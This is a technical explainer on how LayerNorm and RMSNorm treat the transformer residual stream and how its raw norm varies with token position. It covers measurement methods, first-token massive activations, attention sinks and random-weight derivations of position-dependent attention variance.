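# LayerNorm, RMSNorm and residual-stream norms across token positions

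## What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to the residual stream

Transformer language models, which include GPT-2, Llama and most current chatbots, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps a vector for each token position, with a few hundred coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer then adds to it. A layer consists of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token.

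Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added. They say a block "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The usual architecture doesn't fix the stream's length, or raw norm, which can differ between layers, between texts, and between the fifth token of a text and the five-thousandth. Differences across positions matter to anyone who studies a model by recording its internal vectors, because a measuring tool may respond to a change in length that never reaches the model's own blocks.

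A normalization step sits between the residual stream and each block, so the blocks never receive the stream at its raw norm. Elhage and colleagues left this step out of their algebra because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That simplification is reasonable for their purpose, but the step has to be included here because the variable scaling is a division by something very close to the raw norm, with a different value at every token.

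### The pre-norm block

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write out the block with an explicit index for position, which makes it easy to see what depends on what. Let $x_{l,i}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and let $N$ stand for the normalization. For a model that attends only to the current and earlier tokens, the layer computes

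$$u_{l,i} = x_{l,i} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(N(x_{l,i});\; N(x_{l,1}), \dots, N(x_{l,i})\big)$$

$$x_{l+1,i} = u_{l,i} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(N(u_{l,i})\big)$$

The two $N$s have separate learned parameters, and the model normalizes the stream once more after the last layer, just before the prediction. In both lines the first term on the right is outside $N$, so the block works on a normalized copy of the stream, called the normalized read, and adds its write to the unnormalized original. If a stream of length 300 receives a small write, the stream's length stays about 300.

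*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes this arrangement, pre-norm, as the current standard. The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition (post-norm), and some newer designs normalize both a block's input and its output. Pre-norm replaced post-norm largely because it is easier to train. Xiong and colleagues showed that its gradients are well behaved at the start of training, and they could train without the learning-rate warm-up that post-norm models had needed.

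### The two formulas

LayerNorm comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. They applied it to the summed inputs of a layer's neurons, after the multiplication by the weights; pre-norm transformers apply the same formula to the residual stream before the weights. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_k = g_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b_k, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2$$

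The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors with one entry per coordinate. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In PyTorch's `LayerNorm`, $\epsilon$ defaults to $10^{-5}$, each entry of $g$ starts at one, and each entry of $b$ starts at zero.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the subtraction of the mean contributes little, and removed it:

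$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_k = g_k\,\frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

PyTorch's *RMSNorm* has no bias either, and its default $\epsilon$ is much smaller, about $10^{-7}$ for 32-bit floating-point numbers. In Zhang and Sennrich's experiments on translation, image classification and other tasks, RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7% to 64%. The Llama models use RMSNorm.

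The vector $x = (7, -1, 7, -1)$ has norm 10. With a gain of one, a bias of zero and $\epsilon$ ignored, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, to get $(4, -4, 4, -4)$, then divides by the standard deviation, 4, to get $(1, -1, 1, -1)$. RMSNorm divides $x$ by its root mean square, $\sqrt{(49+1+49+1)/4} = 5$, to get $(1.4, -0.2, 1.4, -0.2)$. The two outputs point in different directions, but both have length 2. In general, ignoring $\epsilon$, every output has length $\sqrt d$ before the gain is applied, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, whatever the length of the input. Multiplying $x$ by ten changes neither output. A gain of $(2, 1, 1, 1)$ would turn the LayerNorm output into $(2, -1, 1, -1)$, which has length 2.65, so after the gain the length depends on which coordinates are large.

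The example exaggerates the difference between the formulas because its mean is large compared with its spread. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that subtracting the mean removes the component of $x$ along the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. If $x$ is at right angles to that vector, its mean is zero, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result apart from the bias. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models released between 2019 and 2024 and measured the angle between $x$ and that vector. In six of the models, the average angle was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. GPT-2 XL averaged 101 degrees, which still puts only about 4% of the squared length along the removed direction. For most questions about length, the two normalizations can therefore be treated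 as the same operation.

### One token at a time

Both formulas compute their statistics from the coordinates of a single vector. PyTorch's example for LayerNorm is a batch of 20 sentences, each of 5 tokens with 10 coordinates, and the layer computes 100 separate means and variances, one pair per token. Ba and colleagues designed it this way with recurrent networks in mind. The older method, batch normalization, would have needed separate stored statistics for every time step, and would have had none for the extra steps when a test sequence was longer than the training sequences. LayerNorm's statistics depend only on the current time step, and all time steps share one gain and one bias.

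LayerNorm and RMSNorm normalize each position separately, without using any information about how the residual stream's norm changes across positions. If the residual vector has norm 50 at the third token and 500 at the three-thousandth, both normalized vectors have norm $\sqrt d$ before the gain. The gain is the same at every position, so it can't correct for a trend across them. Attention does compare positions, but it uses the normalized vectors.

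Measurements on real models show that this works thoroughly and that the gain matters more than one might expect. The table gives the mean, standard deviation and largest value of the residual stream's length, before and after the normalization in front of the attention block, for four of the models Gupta and colleagues measured.

| Model | $\sqrt d$ | Raw norm | Largest | Norm after normalization | Largest |
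|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40 | 236.9 ± 37.0 | 7,186 | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 37.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 64 | 216.0 ± 24.6 | 3,119 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 133.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 64 | 44.3 ± 19.6 | 3,288 | 26.2 ± 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 12.1 ± 3.2 | 549 | 29.5 ± 0.6 | 46.2 |

In Llama-3-8B, normalization reduces the standard deviation of vector length from 26% of the mean to 2%, and the longest vector from 45 times the mean to 1.6 times. Gupta and colleagues call the effect of gain and bias on length marginal, but this seems inconsistent with their own averages, since the normalized vectors in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B are only about half as long as $\sqrt d$. The blocks receive vectors of roughly constant length, and that length is learned. These figures pool tokens from all positions, so they don't show where in a text the very long vectors occur.

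### Growth over layers and change over positions

"The residual norm grows" can mean that the raw norm increases from layer to layer at a fixed token position, or from position to position within a text at a fixed layer. The better-known results concern growth across layers.

The standard reference is a blog post, Heimersheim and Turner (2023), *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. They ran dozens of short texts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, and found that the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. They favour an explanation based on the normalization of each block's input. Suppose a later block would do better without some vector $v$ already in the stream. To cancel it, the block has to write exactly $-v$. But the block reads $v$ divided by the length of the whole stream, so it can recover the right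 size for its write only if that length is predictable. Making each new write a little larger is easier, and it reduces $v$'s share of the stream.

The evidence for this is uneven. The growth seems to come from the weights. The attention blocks' weight matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the blocks' outputs, and MLPs fed random normalized vectors produced outputs that grew at the observed rate over layers 30 to 43, although these outputs were much larger than real ones. The two conceded in the comments that they had "only a guess" about why training would produce such weights. Some of the Pythia models also fit the explanation poorly, because their norm falls again in the last layers.

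Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose that $L$ blocks have each written an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so the stream has an expected squared length of $L$ and a length of about $\sqrt L$. After 100 such writes the length is about 10, and one more write of length 1 at right angles turns the stream by less than 6 degrees. A late block must therefore produce a vector of length around $\sqrt L$ to overwrite the stream's contents. The input norm did rise with depth in a half-billion-parameter GPT that they trained. The weak point of the argument is the independence assumption. Heimersheim and Turner had tried the same addition rule on GPT-2 XL, and it predicted far less growth than they observed, which suggests that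 real writes point partly along the existing stream.

None of this shows how the norm varies across positions within a layer. If the norm is 100 at every position in layer 10 and grows by 4.5% per layer, it is about 155 at every position in layer 20. A model could also have little growth with depth but a steep trend across positions. Heimersheim and Turner did find that the first position behaved quite differently from the others, so they left it out of their averages.

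### What a probe and a sparse autoencoder compute

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded activations, for instance to tell whether the model is processing a true or a false statement. It computes a score $w \cdot x + c$, where the vector $w$ and the constant $c$ are fitted to labelled examples, and classifies $x$ as positive when the score exceeds zero. The product $w \cdot x$ equals the length of $w$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. If $x$ is a raw residual-stream vector, its norm therefore scales $w \cdot x$ but not $c$.

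A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions without labels, usually many more directions than the stream has coordinates, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In the basic version, an encoder computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder computes the reconstruction $\hat x = W_d f + b_d$. Each entry of $f$ is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can recognise. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. The raw norm of $x$ affects both which latents rise above the encoder's fixed thresholds and how large the error is. For the same relative error, a vector ten times as long can contribute a hundred times as much to the training objective.

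If the residual stream at late positions had twice the norm but the same direction as at early positions, the next block would receive the same normalized input, apart from a small difference due to $\epsilon$. The value of $w \cdot x$ measured by a linear probe on the raw stream would double, and an SAE might activate latents that are inactive at early positions. The next block's output would stay the same size, so adding it would change the stream's direction less, and this would affect later blocks because they read that direction. We therefore need to separate changes in raw norm that affect the model's later computation from those that affect only measurements made with probes and SAEs.

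## Measuring how the norm changes with token position

We have to measure the norm at each token position to find out where in a text the very long vectors in Gupta and colleagues' data occur, and whether the norm follows any trend over the other tokens. The measurement is simple, but the choice of which tokens to average over can change the result more than tenfold.

### The procedure

Measuring the norm at a single layer keeps growth with depth from being mistaken for a change with position. The vector to measure is the residual stream after a block has added its output and before the next normalization. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) gives its main figures for a layer three quarters of the way through each network, which is layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B.

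Then run many texts through the model and compute the norm at every position. For position $i$ of text $n$, at the chosen layer $l$, this is

$$r_{n,i} = \lVert x^{(n)}_{l,i} \rVert$$

A good summary of the norm at each position is the median of $r_{n,i}$ over the texts, together with a measure of spread. Outliers in this kind of data are so large that the mean can be misleading. For example, if 99 texts have a norm of 10 at some position and one text has a norm of 1,000, the median is 10 but the mean is 19.9. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is a robust measure of spread. Aparin and Gaintseva use the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It allows comparisons between models whose norms differ in scale, but it is as sensitive to outliers as the mean.

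The first token is best treated separately. The Llama tokenizer automatically puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text, while Qwen models start with the text's own first token. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the first position can attend only to itself, so its residual stream at every layer depends only on the token there. If that token is always BOS, the first position has the same norm in every text. A plot of only the spread across texts would then show zero at that position, even if its norm were a hundred times larger than the norm anywhere else.

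Delimiters, such as the tokens that mark the end of a document, need the same treatment. In a pre-norm model trained for *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026), document-boundary tokens reached a root mean square of 425, compared with 11.5 for regular tokens. If a dataset packs several short documents into each sequence, and boundaries happen to be more common late in the sequence, the average norm would rise with position even if the norms of ordinary tokens stayed the same. Searching for outliers at other positions is also worthwhile, because retraining the same architecture from a different random seed can move them.

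Prompt tokens and generated tokens should be plotted as separate curves. Generated tokens always come later, and the model's text differs in style from the text people give it, so a single curve could have a step at the border that is unrelated to position. To compare the two kinds of text at the same positions, one can feed the model a continuation that a person wrote instead of letting it generate. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) uses this method to study how long a prompt continues to affect a model's internal vectors.

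The last precaution is to keep the mix of text similar at every position. Chat transcripts often begin with the same instructions, and articles begin with titles and end with references. If code had larger norms than prose and tended to come late in the transcripts, the norm would seem to grow with position. Cutting windows from random points in long documents removes most of this problem, since any kind of passage is then about as likely at position 50 as at position 1,500. A stricter test puts different amounts of unrelated text before the same passage. A change in the passage's norms could then come from its position or from the preceding text, so each prefix length needs many different prefixes. Every text should also be long enough to reach the last position on the plot. Otherwise the late positions contain only text from long documents, which may differ from short ones.

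For long texts, it makes sense to space measurements logarithmically. Xiang measures in windows of 16 tokens that end at positions 16, 32, 64 and so on up to 2,048, and labels each window by its centre. Labelling by the end raised the estimated rates of decay, because the first windows are wide compared with their distance from the start. Xiang averages the vectors within each window, but for raw norms one should compute each vector's length first and then average the lengths. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ both have length 5, but their average, $(3, 0)$, has length 3.

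### Norms in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva took the most useful measurements so far. They were studying activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors, and wanted to know whether they could treat the norm as constant. They measured it in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on ten corpora that included web pages, scientific papers, stories, news and code. The table gives the CV of the raw norm at 75% depth, averaged over the corpora, for three sets of tokens: the last token of each prompt, all prompt tokens pooled, and generated tokens.

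| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |

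For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, someone who looked only at the last prompt token would conclude that the norm is nearly constant, and someone who pooled all prompt tokens would conclude that it varies wildly. Pooling inflates the figure because it combines two sources of variation. If every position has the same number of texts, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Mean}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_n(r_{n,i})\big] + \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathrm{Mean}_n(r_{n,i})\big]$$

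The first term is the variation between texts at the same position, averaged over positions. The second is the variation between the average norms of different positions, and one extreme position is enough to make it large. For example, if every prompt has 100 tokens, the first with a norm of 200 and the other 99 with a norm of 10, the mean is 11.9, the standard deviation is 18.9, and the CV is 159%, even though the texts don't differ. With 1,000 tokens and the same norms, the CV would be 59%, so the pooled CV also depends on prompt length, because longer prompts dilute the effect of the first token. Aparin and Gaintseva saw this dilution when they pooled more positions from the start of the prompt.

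The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the outliers are. In 100-token prompts, a single large first token would need a norm about 17 times that of the others to produce Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 140%, and about 94 times to produce Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 479%. These multiples are only illustrative, because real prompts vary in length and their other tokens vary in norm.

In the prompts, position affects the average norm most clearly at the first token in the Llama and Qwen models. Over generated tokens, the average norm at a fixed layer is nearly constant in most of the instruction-tuned models. The CVs in the last column support this. A norm that doubled steadily from the first generated token to the last would give a CV of 19% even if nothing else varied, and all five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models have CVs below that.

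It is less clear how far this plateau extends. Aparin and Gaintseva don't specify the length of the profiles in the text, but their models generated 128 tokens at a time in the steering tests. It seems safest to apply the result only to short outputs.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, with a CV of 89.6% for generated tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva describe its norms as less stable when it generates freely, with more variation at later layers, but don't identify the tokens responsible. A base model often runs past the natural end of a document, so large norms at document boundaries are one possible cause. Measuring the delimiter tokens separately would test this. A high CV can result from either a trend over positions or a few scattered outliers.

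In Gemma-2-9B-it, much more of the variation is between texts at the same position than in the other models. The norm of its last prompt token has a CV of 52.7% across texts, and pooling all prompt tokens raises the CV only to 99.6%. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the placement of Gemma's normalization layers causes this, but they didn't test it. Because texts vary so much at each position, measuring a trend in Gemma takes more data. With 100 texts, the standard error of the average norm at one position is about 5% of the average when the CV is 53%, and under 1% when the CV is 8%, so noise could hide a trend in Gemma that would be clear in Llama.

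The CV also depends on the corpus. For the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ranges from 5.2% on biomedical questions to 13.2% on news articles. Part of the difference may be because questions mostly end in the same punctuation mark, while an excerpt from an article can end on almost any word. In Gemma, the CV ranges from 17% on the biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

### The first-token outlier

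The very large norm at the first token usually comes from a few coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition, which requires an absolute value that is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. One such coordinate can determine the vector's norm. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2, its norm is 12.8, and raising a single coordinate to 300 increases the norm to about 300.

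Massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little information. An attention head's weights on the current and earlier tokens must add up to one, even when none of these tokens is relevant. In most models, the weight then goes to the first token.

In GPT-2, the first token's norm is much larger than the norms at other positions in most layers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. The first token's norm rose from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 and was typically close to ten times the norm at other positions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a first-position norm more than ten times the others in GPT-2 Small, except in the early layers and the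 final layer. Measuring only the final layer of that model would therefore miss the outlier.

Newer models also have a larger norm at the first position, but how much larger varies widely. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that this norm peaks at 310 times the norm elsewhere in Llama-3.1-8B and at 11 times in Gemma-3-12b. Even the smaller ratio can reverse a conclusion. On the paper's main statistic, which compares a model's representations at different layers, Gemma-3-12b was the only model on one side of a reference value, 17% away from it. Every control for outliers, including scaling all token vectors to the same length, put it on the other side, 27% to 42% away.

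In many models the outlier depends partly on the BOS token, not just on the first position. Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to the ninth position in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The head that attended most strongly to BOS then put 92% of its attention there in Llama and 94% in Mistral, averaged over later tokens. In Llama, the head that attended most strongly to the first position still put 59% of its attention there. When the researchers replaced BOS with a random uncommon word, the first position's share fell below 5% in Llama and below 40% in Mistral. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, the strongest head puts nearly all its attention on the first position. These experiments measured attention, not norm, but they suggest checking where the special tokens are before dropping position one from a dataset.

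### Where the outlier comes from

The norm jumps abruptly. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations first appear between layers 2 and 7 in all ten models they tested. For example, they first appear at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for inputs of about 10 tokens and of more than 1,000, and for questions, mathematics and ordinary prose. After that layer, the first token's norm stayed roughly constant through the middle of the network.

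Shi and colleagues traced how the first token's massive activations arise in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, normalization affects the first token much as it does other tokens. At layer 7, the normalization before the MLP has large gains on the coordinates where the first token's vector is concentrated, so the first token's MLP input has an unusually large norm. The MLP then amplifies it much further and adds the result to the residual stream. When they removed the MLP from this layer, large activations still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. When they removed only the normalization before the MLP, the massive activations persisted but were much smaller.

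Studies conflict on some details. Baroni and colleagues attribute GPT-2 Medium's jump to attention in layer 3, not to an MLP, so the mechanism may differ between architectures. For Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues place the first appearance at layer 6, but *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports that the ratio peaks at layer 2, which would mean the outlier was already there four layers earlier. Differences in how the two studies define or number layers might explain this. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, measuring the norm at every layer of the model in question is better than relying on a published layer number.

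McClendon and colleagues studied how massive activations develop during training, using their own models of about 51 million parameters and the published training checkpoints of the Pythia models. Which coordinates have massive activations is largely a matter of chance. Three versions of Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds, had no overlap among their three largest coordinates at the sink token. The position of the sink also varied between seeds. In the version they followed most closely, the three largest coordinates were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

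The size of the activations depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from a point near the peak without weight decay, the typical size of the activations kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. The peak varied roughly with the inverse square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak. Otherwise identical models can therefore have different outliers if they are trained differently.

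They also test an explanation for why training produces such long vectors. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their gradients accumulate there during training. Normalization divides those gradients by the root mean square of the sink's vector, so a longer vector receives smaller updates. When they set individual large coordinates to zero, the gradient grew roughly in inverse proportion to the root mean square, as this explanation predicts.

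Baroni and colleagues' main experiment also ties the outlier to normalization. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while changing LayerNorm to divide each vector by a fixed number instead of its own standard deviation. In the resulting GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer, and the model's predictions were only slightly worse. The training objective included a penalty for differences in scale between positions, but the norms changed in the same way without it. The share of attention heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%. Since the attention sinks mostly survived, a large norm can't be their only cause.

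### Late positions and long texts

The evidence so far suggests that the norm plateaus after the first few tokens. None of these studies reports a raw norm that steadily grows or declines at late positions. The direct evidence comes from Aparin and Gaintseva, who found nearly constant norms over generated tokens in most of the instruction-tuned models. Baroni and colleagues went up to 512 tokens, but they combined all positions after the first, so their results can't show a trend across those positions.

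Xiang's measurements extend further, to 1,920 tokens in Pythia and 2,048 in Qwen, but they track a different quantity, the variance of the residual stream at a given position across several continuations of one prompt. In the trained models this variance stays essentially constant as the text gets longer. It would have quadrupled if the text-dependent part of each vector had doubled in length, so the result is evidence against strong growth in that part. But it can't rule out growth in a positional offset, a component of the average activation that changes with position regardless of the text, because an offset common to all continuations adds to the raw norm but not to the differences between them.

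*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that its SAEs reconstructed later token positions less accurately, which hints at some change at those positions. The paper suggests that the residual stream contains more features there, but the result doesn't show that its norm is larger.

These measurements all stop at around 2,000 tokens, while the Llama 3.1 models accept 128,000, and Pythia's were within the 2,048-token context it was trained on. They don't show how the raw norm changes over tens of thousands of tokens or beyond the trained length. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) finds that the distribution of attention outputs shifts at lengths beyond training, but in a model with one layer and one attention head.

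The norm does clearly grow with position in Mamba-2, which is a recurrent model rather than a transformer. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) shows that the norm of the internal state in Mamba-2 130M increases over time, including past the length the model was trained on. Mamba-2 updates a single fixed-size state at every token, so the state's contents can accumulate over the text. A transformer starts each position from a new token embedding and adds the same number of writes to it at every position, which gives no comparable reason to expect growth. In Mamba-2, a training change that allowed the model to handle long texts also made the state's norm larger at almost every position, so the large norm was not what had made the model fail on them.

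## Why the norm depends on position

A transformer starts each position from a new token embedding rather than from the previous position's vector. Earlier positions affect later ones only through attention, which reads normalized copies of their vectors, so their norms don't carry over. The norm therefore can't build up from token to token just because a text is long.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that MLPs and normalization layers apply the same function at every position. Unless the text itself changes, a trend across positions must therefore start in attention or in the positional encoding, which represents word order.

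### How position enters

Some older models, including GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, which can change the norm directly. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) measures the variance of these vectors' coordinates, which is close to their squared length divided by $d$. The variance is exceptionally high at the first position and very low at the last, and no position in between is comparably extreme. These vectors can change the norm at the two ends of the context window, but there is little reason to expect them to produce a steady trend through the middle.

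Most newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which work inside attention. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can attend to. It scores each key against the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the rotation's effect on a score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream, and *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that the stream therefore starts as the token's embedding alone.

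Absolute position still affects the result. Ruscio and colleagues show this for a head whose scores depend only on distance. If the score at distance $k$ is $s(k)$, the weight that position $m$ gives to a token at that distance is

$$\frac{e^{s(k)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} e^{s(j)}}$$

The denominator gains a term at every new position. If $e^{s(k)}$ halves with each step of distance, the denominator is 1 at the first position, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third. By the tenth it is within 0.1% of its limit of 2, so absolute position has almost no further effect on that head.

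Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position explains about attention beyond what distance between tokens explains, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The effect was about four times as large over the first five tokens as over the next seven, then fell by half, and was small after the first 25. In Llama it was about equally strong on ordinary text and on random tokens, so it comes more from the architecture and weights than from the content. The study measured attention rather than norms, but its results suggest looking for positional effects mainly at the start of a text.

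### Averaging makes attention outputs smaller

At the first position, an attention head can only return that token's own value. At later positions it averages several values, which partly cancel if they point in unrelated directions. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan et al., 2023) calculates the size of this effect for a pre-norm model with random weights and no positional encoding.

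They draw every coordinate of the embeddings, and every entry of the weight matrices, independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$. The model has width $d = 768$ and 12 attention heads. The calculation for the first attention block has five steps:

1. LayerNorm rescales each embedding so that its coordinates have a variance of about 1.
2. Each coordinate of a value is a sum of 768 products, so it has variance $d\sigma^2 = 0.307$.
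3. The attention scores have a variance of only $d^2\sigma^4/12 \approx 0.0079$. Their standard deviation is about 0.09, so the weights typically differ from $1/m$ by about 9%, and one can treat them as equal.
4. The average of $m$ independent values has variance $d\sigma^2/m$.
5. The output matrix multiplies the variance by $d\sigma^2$ again, which gives $d^2\sigma^4/m = 0.0944/m$.

The block adds this write to the embedding, whose coordinates have variance $\sigma^2 = 0.0004$. The two are uncorrelated, so the stream's variance per coordinate is

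$$\sigma^2 + \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m} = 0.0004 + \frac{0.0944}{m}$$

The mean is zero, so the square root of this variance is the stream's root mean square, and multiplying that by $\sqrt{768}$ gives its norm.

| Position | Variance of the write | Variance of the stream | Root mean square | Embedding's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0944 | 0.0948 | 0.308 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.00944 | 0.00984 | 0.099 | 4% |
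| 100 | 0.000944 | 0.00134 | 0.037 | 30% |
| 512 | 0.000184 | 0.000584 | 0.024 | 68% |

The root mean square falls about 12.7-fold from position 1 to position 512. Most of the drop occurs by position 100, where the value is 8.4 times smaller than at position 1. It cannot fall below 0.02, the embedding's own contribution. The vector also changes direction, because it consists almost entirely of the attention write at the first position but mostly of the token's own embedding at the last.

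The derivation depends on the causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. In a model like BERT, where every token sees the whole text of length $N$, the variance of the write would be $d^2\sigma^4/N$ at every position. With the mask, Chi and colleagues could train a small classifier to estimate a token's position from the outputs of a frozen random model, and the estimates improved as they added layers.

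Equal weights aren't essential. If the weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ don't depend on the values, and the values are independent with mean zero and variance $v$, the output has variance

$$v\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j^2$$

Equal weights make the sum $1/m$. If the scores are normally distributed with variance $s^2$, the sum is about $e^{s^2}/m$ over long texts, which still falls as $1/m$ but from a higher level. *LEDiT* (2025) also derives a variance that depends on position, using random scores instead of equal weights. Chi and colleagues tried $\sigma = 0.2$, which by their formula gives the scores a variance of about 79 and makes the weights very unequal. The output variance no longer followed $1/m$ closely, but it still fell with position. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) confirmed the basic result in a random attention block with 32 tokens, where the standard deviation of the output followed the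 $1/\sqrt m$ curve almost perfectly.

The 12.7-fold fall is much less general. It occurs because the embeddings are tiny. LayerNorm scales them up about 50-fold before attention, so the first position receives a write with 236 times the embedding's variance. Chi and colleagues also leave out the MLP. If an MLP after attention added a write with variance 0.1 per coordinate at every position, the root mean square would fall only 1.4-fold from position 1 to position 512.

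Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, derive a more general formula for random weights that allows for similarity between tokens. They replace the attention weights with equal ones and assume that every pair of normalized token vectors has the same correlation $\rho$. The expected squared norm after attention is then

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta}{m}, \qquad \alpha = d + d^2\sigma_W^2\,\rho, \qquad \beta = d^2\sigma_W^2\,(1-\rho)$$

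where $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of the entries in the combined value and output matrix. The first $d$ in $\alpha$ is the squared norm of the vector entering the block, which in their post-norm model is the same at every position. In a pre-norm model, the stream's actual squared norm would take its place. A companion lemma shows that when all input vectors have the same norm, the expected squared norm after the MLP is the same at every position.

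With their initialization, $d\sigma_W^2 = 1/9$. If the tokens are uncorrelated, the norm is about 5% higher at the first position than at late positions. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference is under 3%. The same mechanism thus produces both a 12.7-fold fall and a 5% fall. The difference between them is largely due to the size of the attention write relative to the incoming vector.

### How much of this survives training

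Chi and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model without positional encodings on web text, using 512-token sequences. In the lowest layer, attention stayed close to uniform, and the variance of its output fell with position much as the formula predicts. The higher layers deviated from both patterns. Chi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the effect persists after training, but their results support this only for the lower layers.

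They suggest that the higher layers rely more on meaning than on position. Wang and colleagues' analysis points to another reason, which applies even before training. Two neighbouring late positions average nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so attention adds similar vectors to both. Each attention block therefore makes the token vectors more alike, which raises $\rho$ for the next layer and shrinks $\beta$. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the equal-weight average from the attention matrices of a random 48-layer model, most of this increase in similarity disappeared.

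For trained models with unequal attention, *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* proves that the variance of any coordinate of an attention block's output approaches zero as the number of tokens $N$ grows. The variance is measured across sequences, with the query held fixed. The proof assumes that the tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution over a finite vocabulary and that the average value vector is zero.

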